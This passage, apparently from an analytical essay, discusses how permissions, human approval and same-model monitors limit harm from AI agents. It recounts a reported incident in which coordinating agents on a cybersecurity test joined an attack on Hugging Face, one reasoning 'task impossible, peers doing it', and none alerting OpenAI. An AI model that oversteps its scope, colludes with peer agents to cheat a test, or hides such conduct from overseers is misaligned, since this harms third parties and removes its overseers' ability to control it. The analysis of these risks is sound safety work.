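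An agent's permissions limit what it can do with a bad fix. A chatbot can only recommend the fix to a person, whereas an agent with write access can apply it directly to a company's code. A check, such as requiring a person to approve the change, could still stop it. A monitor that runs on the same model is a weaker check because it may make the same error.

All four conditions were present in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working independently on a very difficult cybersecurity test, and about 1,200 of them found one another on a message board. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. One agent noted that this was outside the intended scope but reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it". A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

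The incident shows that the conditions need not be independent. The same test gave the agents a common reason to cheat and a common set of tools, and they all worked under the same monitoring. Multiplying four separate probabilities would therefore understate the chance that the conditions occur together. The incident does not show that web search could spread such cheating, because the agents shared text through the board.
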